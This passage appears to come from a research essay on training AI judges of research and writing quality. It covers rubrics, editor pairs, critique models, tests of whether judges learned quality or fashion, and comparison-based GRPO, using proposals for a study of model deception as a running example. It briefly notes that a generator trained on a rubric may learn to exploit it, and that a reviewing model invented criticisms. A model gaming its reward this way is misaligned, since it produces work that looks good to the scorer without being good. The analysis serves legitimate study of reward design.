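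Review scores and citations probably agree about extreme cases and differ about ordinary ones. A judge trained on citations could separate ICLR's best-reviewed papers from its worst, but review scores at NeurIPS in 2014 barely predicted citations among the accepted papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026) combines the two kinds of label by fine-tuning a model on 20,861 conference reviews, then using GRPO to align it with the papers' long-term impact. For the deception proposals, where a sound experiment matters more than a popular one, reviewers' soundness scores would be a better main label than citations, even though fewer scores are available.

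The judge's input matters as much as the label. Gong and colleagues' pitches contain little about methods, and Scientific Judge receives only a title and an abstract. Two versions of the deception study could have the same question and framing but differ in whether the control condition works. Neither judge could tell them apart if the short text didn't mention the control. To detect this fault, a judge needs the full plan as input.

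## Using the text of critiques as well as the verdict

A judge trained on verdicts can rank one draft of the deception study above another, but reviewers' comments and editors' changes can also show what is wrong with the weaker draft.

### What a critique adds to a score

Suppose the reviewer who gave a deception proposal a 4, because its control could not separate lying from honest error, had also suggested asking the same questions in a setting where the model gains nothing by lying. The critique would show which part of the draft earned the low mark. Its explanation of the fault could become a criterion for marking other drafts, and the suggested fix could be used to write a second draft to compare with the first.

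A proposed repair helps only if the revising model can carry it out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks by varying the critic and the reviser separately. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated higher, but on average the same reviser followed them no more closely and improved its text little more. When a larger reviser worked from the same critiques, it followed them substantially more closely and improved the text substantially more. A critique that an expert would find impressive may therefore do little for a small generator.

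Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for one reviser. The reward depended on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This critic outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training, although models rather than people did the scoring.

### Edits as preferences

An editor who rewrites a paragraph presumably thinks the new version is better. The two versions therefore form a preference pair, even if the editor never explains the changes.

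Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction drafted by language models and edited by trained writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The team trained several judges on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs, showing each pair in both orders so that the judge couldn't learn a bias toward either position. The best judge was built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

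The judges were tested on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table also shows results for Pangram's AI-text detector and OpenAI's o3, the best general model tested.

| What the pairs compare | Pairs | Edit-trained judge | AI-text detector | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine text | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Long stories, including human and machine ones | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
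| Machine drafts and experts' edits | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Two machine answers, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The average slightly overstates the judge's performance because it gives each dataset equal weight. Counting every comparison equally would lower it to 70.0%. The near-perfect result on human and machine text may also reflect only an ability to recognise machine prose, since the detector did just as well.

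The judge's accuracy on experts' edits is better evidence that it learned something about quality, because the detector was close to chance on those edits. o3 did worse than chance on them, so it usually preferred the unedited machine draft. But the judge's 51.0% accuracy on the public's choices suggests that what it learned from editors doesn't carry over to everything people like in an answer.

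Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the judge with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on the experts' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision that the judge scored highest. The judge's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the original 2.26.

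The writers agreed with the judge in 66% of comparisons. This figure is hard to interpret because the team had discarded every revision that the judge scored below the original. Whenever the writers preferred a revision to the original, that counted as agreement with the judge, even if the improvement came from the editing model. The difference in rank between the judge's choice and the random revision is clearer evidence that the judge helped.

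Agreement also depended on the gap between the judge's scores. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 80% of the time when the gap was over 3 points, but only 55% of the time when it was half a point or less. Drafts from one generator will often score within half a point of each other.

Edits of machine prose mostly teach a judge what is wrong with machine prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their judge had not fully learned to reward better human writing, so they added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data for a later version. They gave every paragraph by five award-winning authors a 10 and every paragraph by published writing students a 7.5. These labels depend on who wrote the text, so they build the writers' prestige into the judge's scores. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, but the test authors included the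 five from the training data.

Later work has kept the pairs but not the professional editor. Kim and colleagues have a generator revise its own draft in response to a critique. If a pairwise assessment favours the revision, the two versions become a training pair, and the generator learns to write more like the revision from the start. Alternating this with further training of the critic raised Qwen3-8B's score on a writing benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72. The method is much cheaper than hiring editors, but the pairs reflect models' judgements of quality.

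### Comments as criteria

Comments can also become a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria against which a model marks each draft. If criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, the weights add up to 1, and each mark $s_c$ is 0, 1 or 2, the reward is:

$$R = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard wanted a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, weighted 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and wrote instructions for a judge model to apply them. Before training the rewriting model, they checked the judge against expert grades it had not seen.

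The same weights can illustrate how a rubric would mark two drafts of the deception study. Suppose reviewers' comments on earlier proposals had produced these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control separates lying from honest error | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| The plan tests its measure on a model known to lie | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| The sample is large enough | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
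| The plan is clear and complete | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.650 | 0.675 |

Draft A gets nothing for its control and full marks elsewhere, so its reward is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.650. Draft B gets 0.35 for its control and half marks elsewhere, so its reward is 0.675. The separate marks show where each draft lost points, which a single score would not.

They also show a weakness of weighted sums. Draft A can't answer its own question, yet it scores almost as well as Draft B. If the judge were slightly lenient and gave Draft A's control a 1, Draft A would win by 0.825 to 0.675. One remedy is to require a working control instead of scoring it as one criterion, so that any draft with a broken control gets zero.

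Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric with an automatic score for whether the search found documents containing the known answer. The rubric made up between 15% and 45% of the reward. They report that the right document appeared in the top three results up to 6 percentage points more often than with a simple pass-or-fail reward. But training on the pass-or-fail reward had made the rewrites worse than the users' original questions:

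| Method | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on a graded automatic score | 71.9% |
| Trained on the graded score and rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The rubric therefore adds about 2 points. This gain is probably real, since the test used about 9,000 questions and all three rubric weights gave similar results. However, the questions covered general knowledge rather than finance, and each had a known answer that a program could look for. The experiment shows that 100 expert explanations can usefully supplement a mechanical check, but it does not show that they can replace one.

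### Rubrics drawn from authors' replies

A general rubric may be too vague to help with a particular paper. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each criticism to train a model that reviews papers. They started with about 40,000 criticisms of 15,819 conference papers on OpenReview, each paired with the part of the authors' reply that addressed it. Reviewers often point out a problem without saying how to fix it, while authors tend to describe a fix because they want their paper accepted.

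GPT-5.4 used each pair to write a diagnosis and a suggested revision, saying what to change, where and how. People audited 500 of the results and found 84.8% acceptable. For a tenth of the examples, GPT-5.4 also compared reference answers with a range of outputs from the model in training, then wrote a rubric. Each rubric contained weighted criteria and strict conditions, and an output that broke any strict condition got a reward of zero.

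Ma and colleagues compared several rewards for training the reviewing model. GPT-5.4 scored the suggestions that resulted:

| Training | Usefulness for revision | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO with one rubric for all papers | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO with a direct score from a judge model | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with a rubric for each criticism | 77.6 | 73.4 |

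The shared rubric did no better than skipping reinforcement learning, so marking every deception proposal against the same four criteria may not help either. A reviewer's comment is valuable partly because it concerns one paper, and merging a hundred comments into one general list may lose that value.

GPT-5.4 wrote the training data and the rubrics, supplied much of the reward and graded the results, so the table may partly measure how well the model learned to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. The trained model's advantage was smaller with human graders, who preferred its suggestions to those of GPT-5.1, prompted to use the same format, in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

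Authors' replies also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong in research. Ma and colleagues kept criticisms that authors could answer with a concrete revision, which excluded disputes about novelty and criticisms of methods that couldn't be fixed. A model trained this way might learn to ask for another comparison or a clearer table, but seldom to say that a study cannot work. When asked about 360 weaknesses that the papers did not appear to have, the trained model correctly reported none in 78% of cases and presumably invented a criticism in most of the rest.

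### Training a model to write the critique

Getting a critique of every new draft requires a model to write them. It is hard to decide what to reward in the model's critiques, because no mechanical checker can grade those either.

One option is to reward critiques that resemble human reviews of the same paper. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* does this with a model that compares the meaning of the two texts, on the assumption that human reviews are the gold standard. The reward also includes points for layout, for a sensible number of literature searches and for citing only papers those searches found. By the paper's averages, training raised the total reward from about 0.05 to 3.97, but closer resemblance to human reviews accounted for only about 0.28 of the increase. Nearly all the rest came from better citations.

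Its human evaluation casts doubt on the assumption. Annotators preferred the trained model's reviews to the human ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the same model before training and 90% for GPT-5.2. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model, so the difference between 80% and 85% could be a single comparison. But if readers already prefer the model's reviews, training it to write more like the human reviewers could make it worse.

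One reason not to reward critiques for resembling human reviews is that annotators can be wrong about which review is better. Another is that human reviewers miss most planted errors. If the original reviewer of a deception study overlooked its broken control, a critique that caught it would resemble the human review less and earn a lower reward.

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reward their model for matching human reviewers only on the overall score. The model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to check, open questions and findings. Every strength or weakness in its review must cite entries in the log. The model is rewarded for valid actions, for completeness and for giving a score close to the human reviewers' average. The reward also includes a judge model's marks for technical depth and for basing criticisms on the paper's content.

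They tested this model and several others on 115 papers, each with one logical error that researchers had planted.

| Model | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, fine-tuned on past reviews | 2% |
| DeepReview, fine-tuned on past reviews | 5% |
| ReviewRL, with the same rewards as ProReviewer but no log | 17% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, a prompted system using a much larger model | 21% |
| ProReviewer | 27% |

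With 115 papers, the gaps among the last three could be due to chance, but the gap between ProReviewer and the two fine-tuned models could not. Those two had learned from the same papers and used the same 8-billion-parameter base model. They had apparently learned to write something that looks like a review, but not to check whether a paper's results support its conclusions. ProReviewer still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

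Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, use no reference reviews. People had rated 1,920 pieces of feedback on short stories for three qualities: whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem, whether it was specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge for each quality, and used the average of the three judges' scores as the reward.

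Five people with writing or editing experience then rated how constructive the feedback was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.55 and the version trained on all three qualities averaged 3.69. A version trained only on whether the advice would improve the story scored highest, at 4.01. It even scored higher than the full version at identifying the biggest problem, 4.45 to 4.24.

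The quality of the three judges may explain this odd result. The judge for the biggest problem was the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, so including it may have added more noise than information, even if the criterion matters to experts. The feedback was also specific from the start, so its specificity had little room to improve.

None of the three judges checks whether a criticism is correct. This may matter little for a story, because the writer can ignore bad advice. But in a deception study, a specific, practical suggestion for fixing a control that already works would waste the generator's training.

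### Separate criteria or one overall impression

A rubric is useful only if the judge marks each criterion separately. If the judge forms one impression of a draft and gives every criterion the same mark, the weighted average equals that mark whatever the weights are, so the rubric provides no more information than a single score.

Stahl and colleagues found that raters kept the three qualities of feedback fairly distinct, with rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.31 (Kendall's tau, where 0 is no relation and 1 is identical order). The raters may have separated the qualities less than these figures suggest, because noise and bunched scores both lower correlations. Raters agreed only moderately with one another, and nearly all the feedback scored close to 5 for specificity.

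The evidence is weaker for machine-written literary reviews. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) built a dataset of 263,911 long stories with scores and comments on 14 criteria, including pacing, originality of theme and depth of character. They had three models score each criterion in a separate prompt, to discourage the models from basing every score on one overall impression, and then checked how closely the scores for different criteria correlated.

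Liu and colleagues dropped one model because 93% of its scores were 10 out of 10. It had the lowest correlations between criteria, which made it seem the best at telling the criteria apart, but scores that vary so little can hardly correlate. The two models they kept used more of the scale, and their scores correlated more strongly across criteria. This could mean that the models were partly scoring an overall impression, or that good stories tend to be good in several ways.

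Small models trained on the dataset learned some criteria much better than others. One version of Qwen3-8B matched the recorded scores with a weighted kappa of 0.73 for world-building but only 0.15 for flexible structure. If all 14 scores reflected the same impression, a model that could predict one should have predicted the others about as well. The scores therefore seem to reflect more than one impression, though some of the difference may be noise. Even when averaged, the two retained models' scores had a reliability of only 0.206, and no human scored any of the stories.

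A more direct test would change one thing at a time, for example by repairing only the control in a deception proposal and having the judge mark it again. A judge that assesses each criterion independently should raise the mark for the control and leave the mark for sample size unchanged.

### Standards that experts cannot state

Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, which could explain why their reasoning judge did worse than judges that answered immediately. If so, a rubric built from experts' comments will miss part of what the experts value. Edits would be a better source, because an editor can improve a sentence without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

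Chakrabarty and colleagues' results give this view some support, since their best judge was trained without stated reasons. But reasons did help a larger model, a judge built on Llama 3.1 70B. The editors had not recorded why they made their changes, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations, guided by five examples from two professional writers. The larger judge averaged 57.6% on the benchmark when trained on the pairs alone and 70.2% when the explanations were added. This shows that plausible reasons can help a judge learn, but it doesn't show that the editors could have explained their own changes.

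Reasoning can also fail for causes unrelated to taste. Liu and colleagues trained three small models to write out their reasoning before reviewing a story. Between 9% and 14% of the reviews were incomplete, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. On stories where Qwen3-8B finished its review both with and without reasoning, the reasoning brought its scores slightly closer to the recorded ones. So the fact that a judge does worse when it reasons isn't good evidence that the standards can't be stated.

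The strongest argument for using stated reasons is that other people can check them, whether or not they caused the verdict. People can do little with a score that comes without an explanation. For example, a reviewer might dislike the prose of a proposal on deception but justify a low score by saying that the experiment's control is broken. If the reviewer is right about the control, the criticism is still useful, and if not, the author can show that the control works.

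In Fang and colleagues' study, two people did such a check on 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews of 30 papers, comparing each point with the log entries it cited and those entries with the paper. For 84% of the points, the entries supported the point and the paper supported the entries. Most of the failures came from entries that misrepresented the paper, often because the model had misread a table or added an interpretation that wasn't in the paper. Tracing errors this way requires the text of the review as well as its scores.

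But relying on reasons that people can check gives more weight to faults that are easy to point to. A reviewer can show that a comparison is missing far more easily than that a question is dull. A generator trained only on a rubric may therefore learn to write careful plans for studies that nobody needs, and may also learn to exploit the rubric itself.

For the deception proposals, a mixed reward is probably the best choice. A rubric of stated criteria can assess the control, the measure and the sample, and set the reward to zero if the control is broken. A judge trained on verdicts can assess whether the question is worth asking, and its score can be blended with the rubric's, much as Bansal and colleagues blended theirs with an automatic score. Researchers who disagree with the result could then see whether they object to a criterion, a weight or the part that nobody has managed to put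 into words.

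## Testing whether the judge learned quality or fashion

A judge that predicts verdicts well may have learned only what reviewers happened to like in the years its record covers. For the deception proposals, that could mean favouring whichever way of studying models was popular at the time. Testing the judge on papers from the same years can't reveal this, because the same fashion shaped both the training and test labels. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about expert taste, and their disagreement suggests what to test.

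### Hume's critics and Bourdieu's classes

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling and not a property of objects, but denied that all tastes are equally good. He concluded that the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of true critics, people with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. He admitted that such critics are rare and hard to identify.

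Sometimes an external check proves a critic right. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the empty barrel turns out to contain a key on a leather thong. Experiments with planted errors test reviewers in the same way, but no such check exists for whether a study is worth doing.

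Hume relied mainly on time and distance to tell quality from fashion. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but his faults become plain once later generations or foreigners read him. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and in Hume's day he still pleased readers in Paris and London. Hume also thought that showy beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull, so a critic should read a work more than once.

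Tong and colleagues cite Hume to support treating citations as a research community's verdict. That stretches his argument, because Hume's standard comes from a few qualified critics, while anyone who publishes can cite. He also expected verdicts on science to last less well than verdicts on poetry, since new theories keep replacing old ones but people still read Virgil.

In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) gives a different explanation of why cultivated people agree. He reports surveys in which preferences in painting, music and literature closely followed education and, to a lesser degree, social origin. In his account, a painting has meaning only for viewers who know its code. They learn it at home and at school, mostly without explicit rules, so taste marks class. He gives the example of fifteenth-century Italian painters' rich clients, who judged pictures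 as merchants would and ranked gold and ultramarine highest because they cost the most. The painters added geometrical devices to flatter their clients' taste for calculation.

Bourdieu's surveys don't show that educated taste is mistaken. Hume would also expect education to matter, because practice improves a critic. The two accounts differ in what they predict when the critics change. If verdicts record quality, qualified people from another period or community should mostly reach the same ones, whereas verdicts that record a group's shared code should change with the group.

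A work's survival over time is weaker evidence of quality than Hume believed, because schools can hand down the same standards for centuries. Critics who didn't learn their standards from earlier critics are more informative.

### Does familiarity make people like bad work?

The accounts also suggest different effects of repeated exposure. Hume's critic should notice more of a bad work's faults on each viewing. But psychologists have often found a *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly. If this effect applies to art regardless of quality, famous works could stay admired because people keep seeing them.

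Cutting (2003) tested this on Impressionist paintings. He took 66 works from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his friends' pictures, and matched each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images. Adults tended to prefer the painting in each pair that appeared in more books, and recognising a painting did not predict preferring it.

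Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often. Children's preferences were unrelated to how often the paintings were reproduced, which counts against that explanation if better paintings are also more immediately appealing. But Hume wouldn't expect children to see the difference in quality, because they haven't had practice judging paintings.

Cutting's classroom experiment is better evidence because he controlled the exposure. He briefly showed psychology students the lesser-known paintings four times as often as the better-known ones. This class and an earlier group of students both judged 14 pairs of paintings by Caillebotte, Cézanne and Degas. On average, 61% of the earlier group preferred the more often reproduced painting, compared with 52% of the class.

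All these paintings were by major Impressionists, and each pair was closely matched. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity can influence a choice between works of similar quality, but not that it can make a bad painting popular. Familiarity could still bias the judge here, because drafts from one generator are usually close in quality too.

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), four philosophers tried the same method with a painter they considered bad. They showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work critics have called kitsch, and by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. After repeated exposure, the students liked Kinkade's paintings less, but their liking for Millais's did not fall. The philosophers concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value.

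It is less clear whether exposure made people like the good paintings more. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, Meskin's co-author Matthew Kieran says it did, but in its own summary the team says only that liking for Millais did not fall in the same way.

Another possible explanation for the Kinkade result, which doesn't involve quality, is that exposure strengthens whatever reaction people begin with. Cutting mentions a 1972 experiment in which the effect of exposure depended on whether the first response was favourable. *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reports a similar limit for images shown too briefly to notice. If university students had already learned to look down on Kinkade, as Bourdieu might expect, seeing more of his work would deepen their dislike. Repeating the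 experiment with people who start out liking Kinkade would help separate the explanations.

A follow-up described by Meskin and colleagues used circular reasoning to select its bad art. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example, but found that they liked his pictures more over time, and dropped him because bad art should not have that effect. An experiment that selects its bad art this way is almost certain to find that people tire of it.

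Together, these experiments suggest that familiarity matters most when works are similar in quality, and that it doesn't make people like every work more. Reviewers of AI papers also see some methods far more often than others. If they respond as Cutting's students did, a deception proposal that uses a familiar method has a small advantage with all of them, so averaging their scores would not remove it.

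### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

A community that judged only by fashion might be expected to punish originality. The two best-known studies of this disagree.

In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues reported an experiment with medical research proposals at a leading university. They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, collected 2,130 scores, and measured each proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores.

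In 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and three colleagues examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 biology and physics journals. They measured novelty by how rarely the journals in a manuscript's reference list are cited together. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. The same gap for conventionality, measured by how common a manuscript's typical combination of journals was, was 16.3 points. A manuscript can score high on both if it adds one unusual combination to an otherwise familiar set of sources.

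Gong and colleagues warn that judges trained on journal decisions may inherit a bias toward incremental work. They cite both studies as evidence, although the second found the reverse. The difference between plans and results may explain much of the conflict between the studies. A new approach is riskier before anyone has tried it, while researchers who submit an unusual finished paper have usually obtained a result worth reporting.

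Neither study shows that reviewers were wrong. The grant study assigned reviewers at random, but it couldn't randomize which proposals were novel, so the novel ones may have been worse. In the journal study, the novel manuscripts later received more citations, so they may have been better. The 2016 result is still more relevant to the deception proposals because they, like grant proposals, are plans. A judge trained on grant scores might well lower the reward for an original design, whereas one trained on journal decisions might favour a conventional framing with one new element.

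### Judges tested on later papers

The most direct check on a trained judge is to test it on work from a later period. Gong and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-30B on management journals' decisions from 2015 to 2020 and another on recent decisions, then tested both on 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025. The version trained on the older decisions classified 56 pitches (46.7%) correctly by tier, and the version trained on recent decisions classified 70 (58.3%) correctly.

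The older version also used "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues infer that it still judged quality well but that journals had become more selective. If so, the decline would matter little for GRPO, because GRPO compares drafts with each other and extra leniency toward all of them largely cancels out.

Shifting standards probably explain only part of the decline. Assuming a bell curve, lowering every boundary until 50% more pitches counted as exceptional would account for about 5 of those 12 points, without changing how a model ranks any two pitches. The remaining 7 could come from outdated taste, from having a quarter fewer training examples (3,368 instead of 4,479), or from chance, since the gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

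The test may also have been too easy. Journals cover the same subjects for decades, so a judge that had only learned which topics belong in which tier would still do fairly well years later. The underlying model, Qwen3-30B, was also pretrained on text from well after 2020 before it was trained on the older decisions, so its pretraining may have taught it which ideas later became popular.

Tong and colleagues also tested their citation judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the year after its training data ended. The best version was as accurate on these as on older papers, but some versions built on other base models were less accurate on the newer papers than on the older ones.

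| Base model | Released | Pairs from the training period | Pairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 61.9% | 66.3% |
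| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 57.9% | 58.7% |

Four of the judges built on models from 2024 lost 7 or 8 points. The same four models without the training lost 2 to 4, so harder pairs can't explain the whole decline. The Qwen3 models may have held up because their training data covered the topics that were popular in early 2025. Tong and colleagues report that training still helped on papers that appeared after each base model's release, so memorization of those papers doesn't explain the gain. But a model's training data can reflect which topics are on the rise without including a particular paper. The two weakest judges didn't decline, so the base model's release date isn't a complete explanation.

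### Why one year is too short

Even a judge that relied entirely on fashion would do well a year later, because most of what is popular one year is still popular the next. Suppose that the popularity of topics correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next, and that each further year multiplies this by 0.9. If a judge is right on 83% of pairs from its own period and scores follow a bell curve, its later accuracy depends on how much of what it learned was fashion:

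| What the judge learned | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only quality | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Half quality, half fashion | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Only fashion | 78% | 67% | 60% |

The half-fashion judge would lose less than 3 points after one year and 13 points after ten. The comparison between Tong and colleagues' two test sets has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it could easily miss the one-year loss. Real fashions in AI may fade faster, which would make a short test more informative, but nobody knows the rate in advance.

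The labels are also a problem. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to ever receive, but a paper from 2025 has had only a year or so to collect them. Early citations mostly show what other researchers were already working on, so a judge could predict them accurately and still predict later ones poorly.

One of the judge's published explanations supports this worry. In it, the judge compares two papers that appeared a week apart in July 2025 and considers their dates, the relevance of their topics, the dynamics of the field and "citation momentum". These are sensible considerations for predicting citations, but few concern whether the method works.

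### IdeaTaste and the ideas researchers went on to pursue

Researchers can also use later papers to test models' own ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a library of papers published through 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computing. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026.

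To compare ideas, one model summarised each text under five headings, including its problem, motivation and proposed approach. Another checked how much of each 2026 paper's idea appeared in the most similar proposals. Rare matches, such as a shared research plan, counted for more than common ones. Human researchers seldom match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched researchers' problems and motivations much more often than researchers' approaches.

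A low match by itself could mean that the models have poor judgement or that they avoid popular ideas. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 experienced reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 54.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
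| Proposals with no match | 46.6 | 61.5 | 37.9 |
| 2026 papers | 70.7 | 75.4 | 49.5 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The two groups' overall ratings differ by about one point, and each group has only 48 proposals. The reviewers also judged the proposals in the same year the papers came out, so they may have shared that year's fashions and expected less of unfamiliar approaches, as in Boudreau's experiment. They identified the models' proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, so hiding the source didn't fully work.

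Comparing the six models gives a stronger reason not to treat resemblance to next year's papers as quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but received the highest, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. A judge that rewarded resemblance would therefore have scored Llama 4 Scout above DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Llama 4 Scout may have matched more ideas because vague proposals are easier to match.

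Such a collection could still help test a judge. If the judge's scores correlate more closely with the matches than with the blind reviewers' ratings, it has probably learned to predict what is coming next in the field.

### A protocol for separating the two

The first step is to lengthen the time gap by training one judge on decisions at least ten years older than the test papers, and another on the same number of recent decisions. Comparing how well the two judges order pairs of papers removes the effect of shifting tier boundaries. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 pairs from each period. The base model should also predate the test papers, but no capable language model is ten years old. A partial remedy is to repeat the comparison with base models released in different years, as happens incidentally in the table of citation judges.

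The next test is to change the community that judges the work. Ideally, the same proposals would go to experts who trained in a different field or country and don't read the same conference papers, like the foreigners in Hume's argument. Testing a judge on another field's record is easier. When Tong and colleagues trained judges only on computer science papers, the one built on Qwen3-30B gained 6.7 points across all fields, about half the 13.0 it gained from training on every field. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B did no worse with this restriction. So something these judges learned carries over between fields, but it could as easily be a preference for broad claims and clear abstracts as a sense of good research. What Gong and colleagues' management judges learned carried over much less.

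The third step is to remove topical vocabulary. In a deception proposal, one could replace the names of popular techniques, well-known models and datasets with plain descriptions, such as "a method for reading the model's internal activity". An expert should confirm that the plan is still equally clear. If the judge's ranking of the drafts changes, the judge was responding to the names. A simple classifier trained on the topic words alone is a useful baseline, since a judge that barely beats it has probably learned little beyond those words.

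Gong and colleagues ran a related test by cutting the management pitches down to short statements of the idea, without most of the theoretical framing and contribution claims. Their GPT-4.1 judge fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano judge fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The short statements still named the topic, so the test shows how much each judge relied on framing but not how much it relied on fashionable subjects.

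The judge should also be tested on works whose reputations have changed. Caillebotte left his collection of Impressionist paintings to the French state in 1894. The prominent painter Jean-Léon Gérôme called such pictures "filth" at the time, and the state eventually took only about half of them. Several are now among the best-known Impressionist works. A judge trained on the official taste of 1890 would presumably have agreed with Gérôme. In science, the equivalents are rejected or ignored papers that later proved important, and celebrated papers whose results failed to replicate. Each test pair should contain one of each kind, so that the original verdict and the later one favor different papers.

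Fifty such pairs would be enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with the later verdict 70% of the time from one that agrees 30% of the time. The pairs should be obscure enough that the base model doesn't already know the later verdict. Later opinion can also be wrong, and exposure may have helped form it. Once Caillebotte's paintings hung in a national museum, they appeared in hundreds of books, and that exposure alone would have made Cutting's students like them a little more. Replications are safer evidence for a reappraisal than renewed admiration, because familiarity with an experiment doesn't change whether it replicates.

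## Training a generator on the judge and measuring the gain

Once a judge can pick the better of two drafts, it can provide the reward for training a generator with GRPO. Showing that the generator's work has improved is harder, because training raises the judge's scores whether or not the work gets better.

### Rewards from a round robin

Tong and colleagues use a variant called *comparison-based GRPO*. The generator writes a group of ideas for one prompt, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

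Suppose the generator writes four versions of the deception study, which make six pairs. If the judge's choices fit a single ranking, the results are:

| Draft | Comparisons won | Reward (win rate) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so draft A's advantage is 0.5 divided by 0.37.

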